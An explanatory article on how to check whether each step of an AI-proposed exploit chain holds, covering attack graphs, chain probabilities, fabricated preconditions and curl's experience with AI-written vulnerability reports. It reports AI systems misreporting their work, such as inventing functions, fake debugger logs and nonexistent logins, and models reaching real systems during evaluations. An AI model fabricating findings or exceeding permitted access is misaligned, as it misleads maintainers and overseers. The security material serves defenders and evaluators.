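# Checking each link of AI-generated exploit chains before acting on them

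## Vulnerabilities, exploits and the chains AI agents propose

An exploit chain is a sequence of steps for breaking into a computer system in which later steps depend on what earlier ones achieved. Human specialists have built such chains for decades. AI systems now propose them too, and often carry them out, so whoever receives a proposed chain has to check whether it works. Every step needs checking because the chain stops at the first false step, even if all the others are sound. Each step, or link, requires certain conditions to hold and has an effect that its author claims it will produce.

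### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how somebody has configured it, that could let a person do what the system should forbid. It counts as a vulnerability even if nobody has ever used it. Publicly known flaws usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which is an entry number in a shared catalogue. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes at length CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The identifier makes sure that everyone means the same flaw, but it doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is.

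A proof of concept is an input or program that demonstrates a vulnerability, often only by making the software fail. For the side door, it would be a video of someone rattling the handle until the door swings open. An exploit uses the vulnerability to produce a real security effect, such as unauthorised access. In the door example, someone walks in and comes out with a file from the manager's office. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, saying that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable but not whether an attacker could use it to do harm.

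Attackers often face a mitigation, a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. A patch repairs the vulnerability itself. Patches take time to reach every machine, so security people also sort vulnerabilities by age. A zero-day is a vulnerability that nobody had reported before, while an N-day is public and has a patch that many systems have yet to install.

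Tests of AI systems often use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the organisers hide a secret value, the flag, inside a vulnerable system and treat its recovery as evidence of a break-in. A cyber range is larger. It is a simulated network in which testers can run an attack of many steps from start to finish.

The last term is AI agent. A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An agent puts the model in a loop so that it can take actions as well as respond. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this loop as observing the current state, choosing an action, executing it and reasoning over the result before the next round. Nie and colleagues, who reviewed 100 papers, also say that researchers use the word inconsistently, for anything from one model with a few tools to a team of models with separate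 roles.

### Two things called a chain

Security writing uses "chain" for two rather different things.

The first kind of chain stays within one program or operating system. Modern software has so many mitigations that a single flaw usually gives an attacker only one narrow forbidden ability, which practitioners call a primitive, such as reading or overwriting a piece of memory. Carlini and colleagues explain why one primitive is seldom enough with the example of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which places its code and data at unpredictable locations in memory. An attacker who can overwrite memory there needs a second flaw that reveals the layout to know where to write. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of organisations in April 2026, produced nearly a dozen working Linux exploits by combining two, three and sometimes four vulnerabilities.

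The other kind of chain is a path across several machines and accounts. It might run from an employee's laptop to a file server, then to an administrator's account, and finally to a customer database. Some links on such a path are not software bugs. A password left in a shared folder, for example, has no CVE identifier, and no vendor will issue a patch for it. Over the summer of 2026, models from four large developers reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

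A chain of the first kind can be one link in a chain of the second. Four chained flaws inside a browser, for example, may be only the first step of a path through a company's network, so a "full chain" in a report could mean either. Someone with the right version of a program can usually rerun the first kind on one computer, but the second kind depends on accounts, permissions and connections that may exist in only one organisation.

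### Exploit generation before language models

Programs that write exploits are older than language models. In 2011, *AEG* (for automatic exploit generation), by Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, described a system that took a program's source code, looked for bugs, and tried to produce a working exploit for each one.

Its main technique was symbolic execution. Ordinarily a program runs on one particular input. Symbolic execution leaves the input as an unknown and records, at every fork in the program, the condition that the input must satisfy to go one way or the other. The conditions along a path add up to a formula, and a solver, a general-purpose piece of mathematical software, looks for a value that makes the formula true. Avgerinos and colleagues could then define an exploit in one line, as an input ε for which

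Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The first predicate, Π_bug, holds when the input makes the program behave unsafely, such as by writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. The second, Π_exploit, holds when the attacker's instructions then take control. The sign between them means "and". An input that satisfies only the first is a proof of concept, as the term is used above.

The second predicate is harder to establish, and reading source code is not enough. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a line that copies twelve bytes into a space of ten. Any reviewer would mark it as a bug, but a modern compiler would round both spaces up to sixteen bytes, so the copy would fit and an attacker could not exploit it in practice. AEG therefore also ran the compiled program to learn how memory was laid out, and added that information to the formula. When the solver found an answer,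 the system fed it to the real program and checked whether a command shell opened, which would let an intruder issue instructions. A test that decides whether a claimed effect occurred is called an oracle. If the formula had no solution, the system moved on to the next potential bug.

AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source projects, including two for previously unknown flaws. It needed source code and was not built to defeat common mitigations such as randomised memory layouts.

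Mayhem, which several of the same researchers presented in 2012, removed the first of these limits by working directly on compiled programs. In *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues used it to demonstrate 29 exploitable vulnerabilities in Linux and Windows software. Its main appeal was that every bug report came with a working exploit, which showed maintainers that an attacker could use the bug. This helped them choose what to fix when they had a long backlog, and the bug database of Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, listed over 90,000 open bugs at the time. The second limit was harder to remove. In *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*, Heelan recalls working on a similar formula-solving method in 2009 and judges that it suits targets with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices, but is not a reasonable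 path to exploits for better-defended software.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, then turned the idea into a tournament, described on its *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. More than 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Their machines had to find flaws in software written for the contest, repair their own copies and probe their opponents', on an isolated network and without human control. A system descended from Mayhem, and also called Mayhem, won the first prize of $2 million. By this time, researchers were using fuzzing as well as formal analysis. Fuzzing means feeding a program vast numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The *Survey of Automated Vulnerability Detection and Exploit Generation Techniques* (2017), which covers Mayhem and the third-placed system, Mechanical Phish, discusses fuzzing alongside symbolic execution.

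Although the contest was between machines and scored automatically, DARPA (2016) called the evening's results provisional. It audited them overnight and confirmed third place only on 7 August, after an extended verification. Mayhem meanwhile went on to play against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, where it finished last, although it was ahead of some of them at times.

### Prose claims and working exploits

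All these systems produced an input to a program, so anyone with a copy of the program could easily check whether the input worked by running the program on it. AEG, for example, had no way to describe an exploit that it had failed to build.

A language-model agent can describe steps of an exploit chain that it never carried out, such as writing a fluent account of the fourth step after getting stuck at the third. In the set-up that Carlini and colleagues used, the agent reads source code in an isolated environment, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the program to test it. It then either reports that it found no bug or produces a written report, a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the flaw. Much of this output is as testable as AEG's. But the written report may also make claims about the flaw's cause and severity, who could reach it and what an attacker could do next,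 and the process doesn't guarantee that the agent has tested any of them.

A working exploit does not confirm that the explanation accompanying it is correct. After several days of manual checking, Carlini and colleagues published walk-throughs of two Linux exploits that Mythos Preview had written. They were very confident that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine, but less confident that they had understood why. Nie and colleagues make the general point that an agent's success at the final task does not show whether it used its evidence faithfully or stayed within its permitted scope.

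By late 2026, an AI agent's claim to have found a complete exploit chain is quite often correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scores 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On 1 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had crossed its hardest cyber range without human help in every completed run, on a network where nobody had planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, though, that the conditions were favourable, with the models' safeguards off, no security team watching, and a setup error that gave the attacker a head start. AI-written reports of both real and false chains arrive in bulk, and readers cannot tell them apart by the writing,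 because both have numbered steps, plausible code and an assured tone.

### Defenders and evaluators

Defenders, who include both the people who maintain software and the staff who run it, must triage vulnerabilities by deciding what to fix and in what order. The queue is long. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that major vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

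A defender therefore needs to know whether the chain would work on their own system, with its particular versions, settings and mitigations. Trying the chain can overturn what a careful reading suggests. In the FreeBSD case, Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the flaw after reading the source code, because a standard mitigation seemed to cover it. Only the attempt to exploit it showed that the mitigation did not apply at that spot. The chain's origin hardly matters to a defender, because the system is just as vulnerable if the agent copied half the chain from an old blog post or a human supplied the difficult step.

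Evaluators measure what a model can do so that developers and governments can decide how to release it and with what safeguards. They therefore need to know where each step in a chain came from. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way a model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold is by being able to find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. In August OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra, and it has since given the model that rating. A single well-timed hint from a human tester would spoil a test of this ability, and so would an exploit the model remembered from its training data.

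The same run can therefore count as a failure for an evaluator and as urgent news for a defender. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 898 real vulnerabilities. To pass, an agent must capture a flag, and a second AI system must judge from the record of the run that the agent used the vulnerability it was given. An agent that gets in through an easier flaw fails the task, but the software's maintainer would want to hear about that flaw the same day. The opposite also happens, because *ExploitGym* runs its tasks both with and without standard mitigations to measure how much they hold an agent back. A success with the mitigations off tells an evaluator something about the model's skill. A defender whose machines all have them on learns of a bug to patch, but does not yet know whether anyone could get in through it.

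## What must be true for each link to hold

An attacker can exploit a bug only under certain conditions, so checking a chain mostly means finding out what each link requires and where the attacker gets it. A link consists of three claims: its preconditions hold, the action is possible once they do, and the stated effect follows. Suppose a report contains the link "log in to the file server and copy the payroll backup". The preconditions are a working account on that server and a network route to it. The action is possible if the server lets that account open the backup folder. The effect follows if the file holds payroll data and isn't, say, an empty file left over from testing.

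The three claims need different evidence. Reviewers can settle many preconditions by checking account lists and firewall settings before anyone tries an attack. Finding out whether the action is possible usually takes a trial. To confirm the effect, somebody has to open the copied file, because copying can finish without an error message and still produce nothing of value.

The links also have to fit together. A chain holds only if the permitted starting point, or the effect of some earlier link, supplies every precondition of every link. The permitted starting point is whatever the attacker may have at the outset, such as an ordinary staff account, along with the facts about the target system as it stands. Write F for that set of facts, and Pᵢ and Eᵢ for the preconditions and effects of link i. The chain fits together if, for every i,

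Pᵢ ⊆ F ∪ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eᵢ₋₁

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∪ pools the sets. A reviewer can do this check on paper. It doesn't prove that any link works, but it exposes a link whose requirements come from nowhere.

### Attack graphs

Researchers gave these ideas an exact form in the early 2000s. Security teams already drew diagrams of the routes an intruder could take through a network, but they drew them by hand, which was slow, prone to error and impractical above about a hundred nodes. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, had a computer do it. Their paper also appears in a technical report for the US Air Force by Longstaff and Wing (2004), *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. It defines an attack graph as

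G = (S, τ, S₀, Sₛ)

Here S is the set of states, τ the possible moves between them, S₀ the states in which the intruder may start, and Sₛ the states in which the intruder has reached the goal. A state describes the services and flaws on each machine in the network, which machines can connect to which, and how much control the intruder has over each one (none, an ordinary user's or an administrator's). An attack is a path from a state in S₀ to a state in Sₛ.

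Each move on the path, called an "atomic attack", corresponds to a link. Its description has four parts: what the intruder must already have or know, what must be true of the network, what the intruder gains, and how the network changes. One of the four atomic attacks in the worked example is a remote login of the kind staff perform every day. It belongs in the graph because an earlier step can make one machine trust logins from another when it shouldn't.

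Sheyner and colleagues found the paths by adapting a model checker, a program that searches the states of a formal model for any that break a given rule. Their rule was that the intruder never gains administrator control of the database machine, so the violations were the attacks. The example had two target machines behind a firewall. Describing a state took 91 bits, which allows 2⁹¹ states, but only 101 were reachable, and the run took about five seconds. With two more machines, four more atomic attacks and some further flaws and firewall settings, the attack graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 connections and took two hours to build.

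A defender can use such a graph to decide which atomic attacks to block. A "critical set" is a set of atomic attacks whose removal leaves the intruder no path to the goal. Finding the smallest critical set is computationally hard, so a companion paper, *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, offers an approximate method with provable error bounds.

*MulVAL*, a tool from Princeton, took a different approach that suited large networks better (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005). It represented the network as a list of facts and the possible links as 24 general rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this follows". Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if a program there has a suitable flaw and accepts network connections, and the attacker can reach it. Existing scanners and vulnerability databases supplied most of the facts. The tool applied the rules until they produced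 no new facts, then compared the result with the organisation's policy on who may read or change what. It could analyse a network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users. The workstations had four known vulnerabilities, but only one led to a policy breach. The other three, in the Linux kernel, required the attacker to already have an account on the machine, and only trusted people had accounts. The administrators patched the first and could leave the other three unpatched, which spared them a reboot. A list of vulnerabilities without their preconditions would have given them no reason to treat the four differently.

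### What the models take for granted

MulVAL is fast partly because it assumes monotonicity, meaning that an attacker never loses anything they gain. The formula with F, Pᵢ and Eᵢ above makes the same assumption, since it only adds facts. The assumption is often harmless, but it fails when a link undoes an earlier effect, for example by crashing a service the next link needs or setting off an alarm that leads someone to close an account the chain depends on.

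The graphs also treat every link as certain once its preconditions hold. In a report for the US standards agency NIST, *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Singhal and Ou (2011) point out that the graphs therefore show what is possible but not how likely it is. They cite a catalogue entry for a web-server flaw, which states that an attacker could crash the server and "possibly execute arbitrary code", an uncertainty that a rule in an attack graph cannot express.

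In 2005 MulVAL had no rules for vulnerabilities that only leak or alter information, and it could analyze 169 of the 202 Red Hat Linux flaws in the catalogue it used. Leaks can matter a great deal in a chain, as in the Linux kernel exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe.

The models also depend on accurate facts about the network. To test how well this worked in practice, Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, gave MulVAL the configuration and scan results of 199 machines in eight invented organisations. Two teams of human specialists then attacked the machines for two days with publicly available tools. They took control of 34 of the 119 machines (29%) that MulVAL had classed as impossible to control fully, but only 6 of the 80 (8%) that it had classed as possible.

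The low success rate on the "possible" machines is weak evidence against the tool, because the teams may have run out of time or never tried the route that MulVAL had found. The 34 "impossible" machines are stronger evidence. In each case the scanner had missed the flaw that the attackers used, so MulVAL treated a true precondition as false. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL corrected its answer for only 7 of the 34. For the other 27, the effect was also wrong. MulVAL's rules treated any flaw exploited over the network as giving the attacker an ordinary user's control, while these flaws gave an administrator's. Once this was corrected too, the tool classed all 40 of the machines that the teams had taken over as possible. The researchers advise caution because this was a single test on unusually vulnerable networks. Still, MulVAL's reasoning from its facts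 was sound throughout, and its answers were wrong because some of the preconditions and effects it was given were wrong.

### Five working links that don't make a chain

The same kind of mistake is easy to make without any software. For example, an AI agent might report a way for any employee of a retailer to read the company's customer records. The permitted starting point is an ordinary staff account. The retailer runs routine jobs at night with a scheduling program, and the agent proposes five links.

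| Link | What it requires | What it provides | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a password in a shared folder | A staff account | A login to the scheduling program, with the right to view jobs | Starting point |
| 2. Look through the list of jobs | The right to view jobs | The name of the job that copies customer records each night | Link 1 |
| 3. Change where that job puts its copy | The job's name and the right to edit jobs | A new destination that all staff can open | The name comes from link 2, the right to edit from nowhere |
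| 4. Wait for the job to run | The new destination | A copy of the records in the open folder | Link 3 |
| 5. Open the copy | A staff account and the copy | The customer records | Starting point and link 4 |

A tester tries each link separately. The password is in the folder and it works. The right job is in the list of jobs. For link 3, the tester logs in with a test account, changes the destination, and sees the change take effect. The job runs that night, and the next morning an ordinary staff account can open the copy. All five tests succeed, and the tester marks the chain as confirmed.

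The chain does not hold, because the test account used for link 3 could edit jobs and the login from link 1 can only view them. The test results were all correct, but for link 3 the tester supplied a precondition that the attacker would have had to obtain, and nothing in the chain provides it. Describing link 1 as giving "access to the scheduling program" would hide this gap, since viewing and editing are both access. The description of each link's effect must therefore specify the account, the machine and the particular right, in terms that a reader can compare with what the next link requires.

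The agent could repair the chain by finding another link that turns the right to view into the right to edit. Alternatively, the chain could start with an employee who can already edit jobs. The five links would then hold, but the claim would apply to a few employees instead of the entire staff and would need a different severity rating.

### The chance that a whole chain works

If five links each have a 90% chance of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that all five work is

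0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. Ten such links give about 35%. For a five-link chain to work nine times in ten, each link would need to work about 98% of the time.

Links are independent if the success of one gives no information about the others, which is rarely true of a real chain. Several links may depend on the same fact. Suppose all five links work if a server runs last year's version of some program, and all fail otherwise. If there is a 90% chance that the server runs that version, each link has a 90% chance of working, and so does the whole chain. If instead each link fails in a different tenth of all attempts, half of the attempts fail and the chain has a 50% chance. Five links at 90% can therefore give the chain any chance from 50% to 90%, and multiplying them to get 59% assumes that they are independent.

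The general formula uses the chance of each link given that the earlier ones have worked:

P(all five) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × P(L₄ | L₁, L₂, L₃) × P(L₅ | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄)

The vertical bar means "given". In the retailer's case, link 3 might work nine times in ten for someone who can edit jobs, but the formula uses the chance that it works for someone who has only what the first two links provide. That chance is zero, so the whole product is zero. The 50% minimum doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when all five chances are measured in the same situation, and the tester measured link 3 in a different one.

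In an example from Sheyner and colleagues, the naive calculation errs in the other direction. They gave their four atomic attacks an 80%, 50%, 95% and 20% chance of setting off an alarm, figures they say they chose arbitrarily. Multiplying the chances of escaping notice at each step would give an intruder a 0.4% chance of getting through unseen, but their model calculated 20%. The alarm system watched only the traffic between the outside and the two target machines, so an intruder who got past it once could move from the first machine to the second unobserved. Adding a sensor between the two machines cut the figure to 2.5%.

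Singhal and Ou attach a conditional probability to every step in a MulVAL graph. They derive many of the numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and also records how complex an attack on it is. High complexity becomes a probability of 0.2, medium 0.6 and low 0.9. In one example, an attacker must take over a web server (0.2) to get at a database server behind it (0.6), so the chance of compromising both is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a severity score of 8.5, but its position in the network makes it hard to reach.

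Simple multiplication stops working once there are several routes, because routes can share steps and loop back on themselves. The calculation then needs special methods. When Singhal and Ou add office computers that can also connect to the database, the database's chance of compromise rises to 0.47. Patching the web server then lowers it only to 0.43, while blocking the connection from the office computers brings it back to 0.12. The inputs are also rough, because an administrator has to make estimates, such as how likely staff are to visit a malicious website, and the three complexity levels are coarse. The results are therefore more useful for comparing repairs than as forecasts. Evaluators can do better where they have measured how often agents pass from one step to the next, but those rates come from particular test networks.

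### Fabricated preconditions

In the retailer's case, a tester accidentally supplied the missing right. AI-written reports often have a similar gap because they take for granted something the attacker would need. Marcel Hellkamp, who created the Python web framework Bottle and writes as defnull, has received a number of such reports. His *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026) describes these fabricated preconditions, which are conditions that a report assumes without showing that they occur.

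One report he received concerned cookies, the small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser. The site signs them with a secret key so that nobody can forge them. According to the report, an attacker who had the key could forge a cookie and run code on the server. That is true, but an attacker with the key has already broken in somewhere, and the report did not show how. Another report concerned an internal function that fails on malformed text. Its proof of concept called the function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it, and the report named no public part of the software through which an outsider could cause the failure. In both cases the action was possible and had the claimed effect, but the report did not show how an attacker could meet the precondition.

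In Hellkamp's experience this happens most often when someone explicitly asks an AI system to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones. He is one maintainer describing his own inbox and offers no count. His checklist is useful however common the problem is, because each item on it tells the reader to look for the source of a precondition:

- Ask for a proof of concept that demonstrates the entire chain under realistic circumstances. Failing that, ask for real examples of how the preconditions could arise by accident or how an attacker could bring them about.
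- If the chain depends on an insecure configuration, look at the software's documentation and default settings, which should be clear and secure.
- If the chain depends on an earlier breach, take that breach out and judge the severity of what remains. Sometimes the assumed breach is worse than the reported flaw.

As defnull puts it, "If preconditions cannot be explained, they should not be assumed." He still thinks maintainers should fix a reported issue if it is a real bug that would make another common bug far more damaging, though usually as an ordinary public issue without a CVE identifier.

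Real attackers do exploit unusual configurations, which is an objection to the item about default settings. One example is a flaw in Apache Tomcat, software that runs web applications. *CVE-2025-24813 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists four conditions that must all hold before an attacker can run code on the server. One is a setting that is off by default, and another depends on which libraries the application includes. A maintainer in a hurry could easily think these conditions were fabricated. But on 1 April 2025, three weeks after the entry appeared, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

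A configuration can also sound more unusual than it is. In July 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in the software administrators use to manage its firewalls, which attackers had already used against what it called a very small number of customers. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), a remote attack works only if the management server is reachable from the internet and its settings don't restrict which computers may connect as clients. Rapid7's *Check Point SmartConsole Authentication Bypass Technical Analysis (CVE-2026-16232)* (2026) notes that the unrestricted setting was a default in the company's testing, so its presence doesn't necessarily mean an administrator was careless.

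The objection shows that a reviewer can't dismiss a chain just because it needs a non-default setting, but the reviewer can still demand evidence. A precondition is fabricated if nobody has shown that it occurs, however common or rare it may be. The Tomcat and Check Point entries both state their conditions precisely enough for an administrator to check them, and attackers have used both flaws against real victims. The severity score is a poor substitute for that check. NVD rates the Tomcat flaw 9.8 out of 10, with low attack complexity, whether or not a server has the dangerous setting on.

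The answer can also differ between the people who write software and those who run it. Hellkamp can reasonably reject a report that assumes a site's owner has ignored the documentation, because no change to Bottle would fix that. But an owner who has set up a site that way does have a vulnerability, and can find out by checking the settings.

### A five-step path through a real cloud platform

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a chain of this sort in its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its cloud-based research platform. They worked on a staging copy that held no real data, but AISI judged that the findings applied equally to the live platform.

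The exercise assumed an attacker who could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine with an ordinary researcher's rights. That is a large assumption, but not a fabricated precondition, because ordinary researchers have this access and AISI states the assumption openly. The exercise could therefore show what a malicious researcher, or someone impersonating one, might do, but not how an outsider would gain that access.

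From there, the models found a mistake in how the platform kept its users apart. An ordinary user could reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. The path took five steps, and one model found it for less than £150 in usage charges, while the whole project cost under £1,000. AISI's engineers judged the path "comprehensible but unintuitive" and thought that a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the mistake and has not published the individual steps. It calls them "independent", but this can only mean that they were separate techniques, since each had its place in a chain and so lacked the independence that the 59% calculation requires.

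AISI's staff found the path in two ways. In one, an agent worked on its own inside the staging copy, and in the other, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran. Both methods tested a running system. The staff also had a model review the platform's source code, which produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical" and the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the issues were less serious than the model had suggested, or not exploitable in practice. Sometimes another part of the code already dealt with the problem and the model had not checked, so a precondition that seemed to hold in one file failed because of another. The code review was the easiest method to set up but took the most human time.

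The staging copy had the same alarms as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions, but a more advanced one flagged some, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. On the live platform, the chance of completing the later steps would therefore depend partly on whether anyone acted on those alerts in time.

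## How AI-written attack claims turn out to be wrong

The AI code review at AISI mostly erred by overrating problems in real code. Other AI-written claims are wrong because the flaw they describe doesn't exist. Anyone checking a chain needs to know which kind of error a claim contains, because each kind affects a different part of the chain.

| Error | What is true | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|
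| Invented evidence | Nothing that anyone has shown | At the action, because there is no flaw to use |
| A real bug with no security consequence | The software misbehaves as described | At a precondition no attacker could realistically meet, or at an effect that gives an attacker nothing new |
| Overstated severity | The vulnerability is real | At the starting point, if the link needs more access than claimed, or at the next link, if it provides less |
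| A proof of concept for something else | The program runs and does something | Perhaps nowhere, but the link is still untested |

The errors also take different amounts of work to catch. A maintainer can search the source code and learn within a minute that a function doesn't exist, but deciding how serious a real vulnerability is can take days of argument about who could reach it and what they would gain. As models have improved, invented evidence has become rare, and most of the remaining errors are about security consequences.

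### Invented functions, crashes and passwords

The curl project offers an unusually detailed public record of this change. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations in devices from phones to cars. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives.

In April 2019 the curl project began paying for reports of real vulnerabilities through a bug bounty. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, dates the bounty's decline to the second half of 2024. In its first five and a half years, curl received 477 reports, of which 15.4% described vulnerabilities, 19.4% ordinary bugs and 65.3% neither. Most reports were therefore already worthless before AI had much to do with them, but the worst took only minutes to dismiss. Stenberg wrote even then that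 long, good-looking reports that turned out to be wrong took the most time.

Language models have made it easy to write long, polished reports. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that, by early July 2025, about 20% of the year's submissions to the curl project were "AI slop" (careless machine-made text), and only about 5% of all submissions had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Every report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each.

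In a talk on 6 October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) debunked one of these reports. The faulty function it named did not exist, and the crash it described does not happen. The report also included a log from a debugger (a tool for inspecting a program as it runs) and the contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash, both of which were fictitious.

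A named function or a described crash normally counts in a report's favour, because a person who gives such details has usually run the program. A language model can give them without running anything, so the maintainer has to look for the function or try to cause the crash.

The slop had become much worse by the winter. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, a set of slides from 1 February, Stenberg (2026) put it at 30–70% of submissions "too often", though he found the exact rate hard to assess. The bounty had ended the day before, having paid more than $100,000 in rewards and brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The project had tried milder measures first. The news site LWN reports that curl added a form requiring people to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people did little because they could open a new account the next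 day.

Curl was hit harder than most projects. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, showed that reports to comparable projects such as Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the same year. AI was not the only cause. Stenberg also complained about human reporters who tried to twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability.

Attackers have had trouble with invented results too. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about an operation it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to do most of the work against about thirty organisations, and broke into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained logins that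 did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. If a login doesn't work, the next link that depends on it fails, so the operators had to check the results just as a defender would. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which was a fair assessment of the models of 2025 but is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

### Real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

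Curl resumed taking reports through HackerOne in March 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by April they were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and almost all showed signs of AI, yet 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood of low-quality AI reports. Curl's bounty ended close to when better models arrived, so its figures can't separate the two effects. But in an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty can't explain.

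These reports are usually right about the code but often wrong about what an attacker could do with it. In his October talk, Stenberg called them "Polished, professional, often wrong about security".

A Claude Mythos Preview scan of curl, for example, which someone else ran for Stenberg, listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities" in 178,000 lines of code. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, was a little amused by the word "confirmed", since the AI had done the confirming. According to the report's note on method, the word meant that the source code for every candidate had been directly inspected a second time, but no one outside the scan had yet agreed that an attacker could gain anything.

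Curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one as a vulnerability, which they rated low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes. Those three fail on the claimed effect, since the software behaves as documented and a programmer who has read the documentation has no reason to rely on anything more.

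Stenberg concluded that the excitement around Mythos was mainly marketing, though he added that this was one code base and the model might do better elsewhere. Others in the industry, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability*, thought the result reflected curl's strong security more than the model's limits. Curl had also fixed two to three hundred bugs found by other AI tools over the previous eight to ten months, leaving fewer to find. The scan is therefore poor evidence of how many vulnerabilities Mythos can find, but better evidence of how far to trust the "confirmed" label, since four of the five findings that carried it did not hold up when people who knew the software reviewed them.

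The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, with barely any false positives. The following month, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits had a similar result after spending a week on curl with AI help, presumably from OpenAI's models. The engineer produced 22 issues. As of Stenberg's newsletter of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

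The most recent figures come from November, after curl had joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects. On November 5, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, with one rated medium severity and 44 rated low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all as low severity. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

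| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to autumn 2024 (477 reports) | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | Under 5% | – |
| 2026, before the November scan | 15–16% (in April) | About 43% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 (45 findings) | 11% | 80% |

The 11% is not quite comparable with the earlier rates, because curl had recently begun treating more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs instead of low-severity vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the scanner's reports were high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

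Of the same 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem. That is close to the rate on Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for open-source software in general. By 2 November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and judged 94.2% of them valid. But "valid" there includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the affected code isn't normally reachable. Curl's maintainers would probably call many of those ordinary bugs. Success rates of 94% and 11% can therefore describe equally accurate work if the first counts every real bug and the second counts only those that endanger someone.

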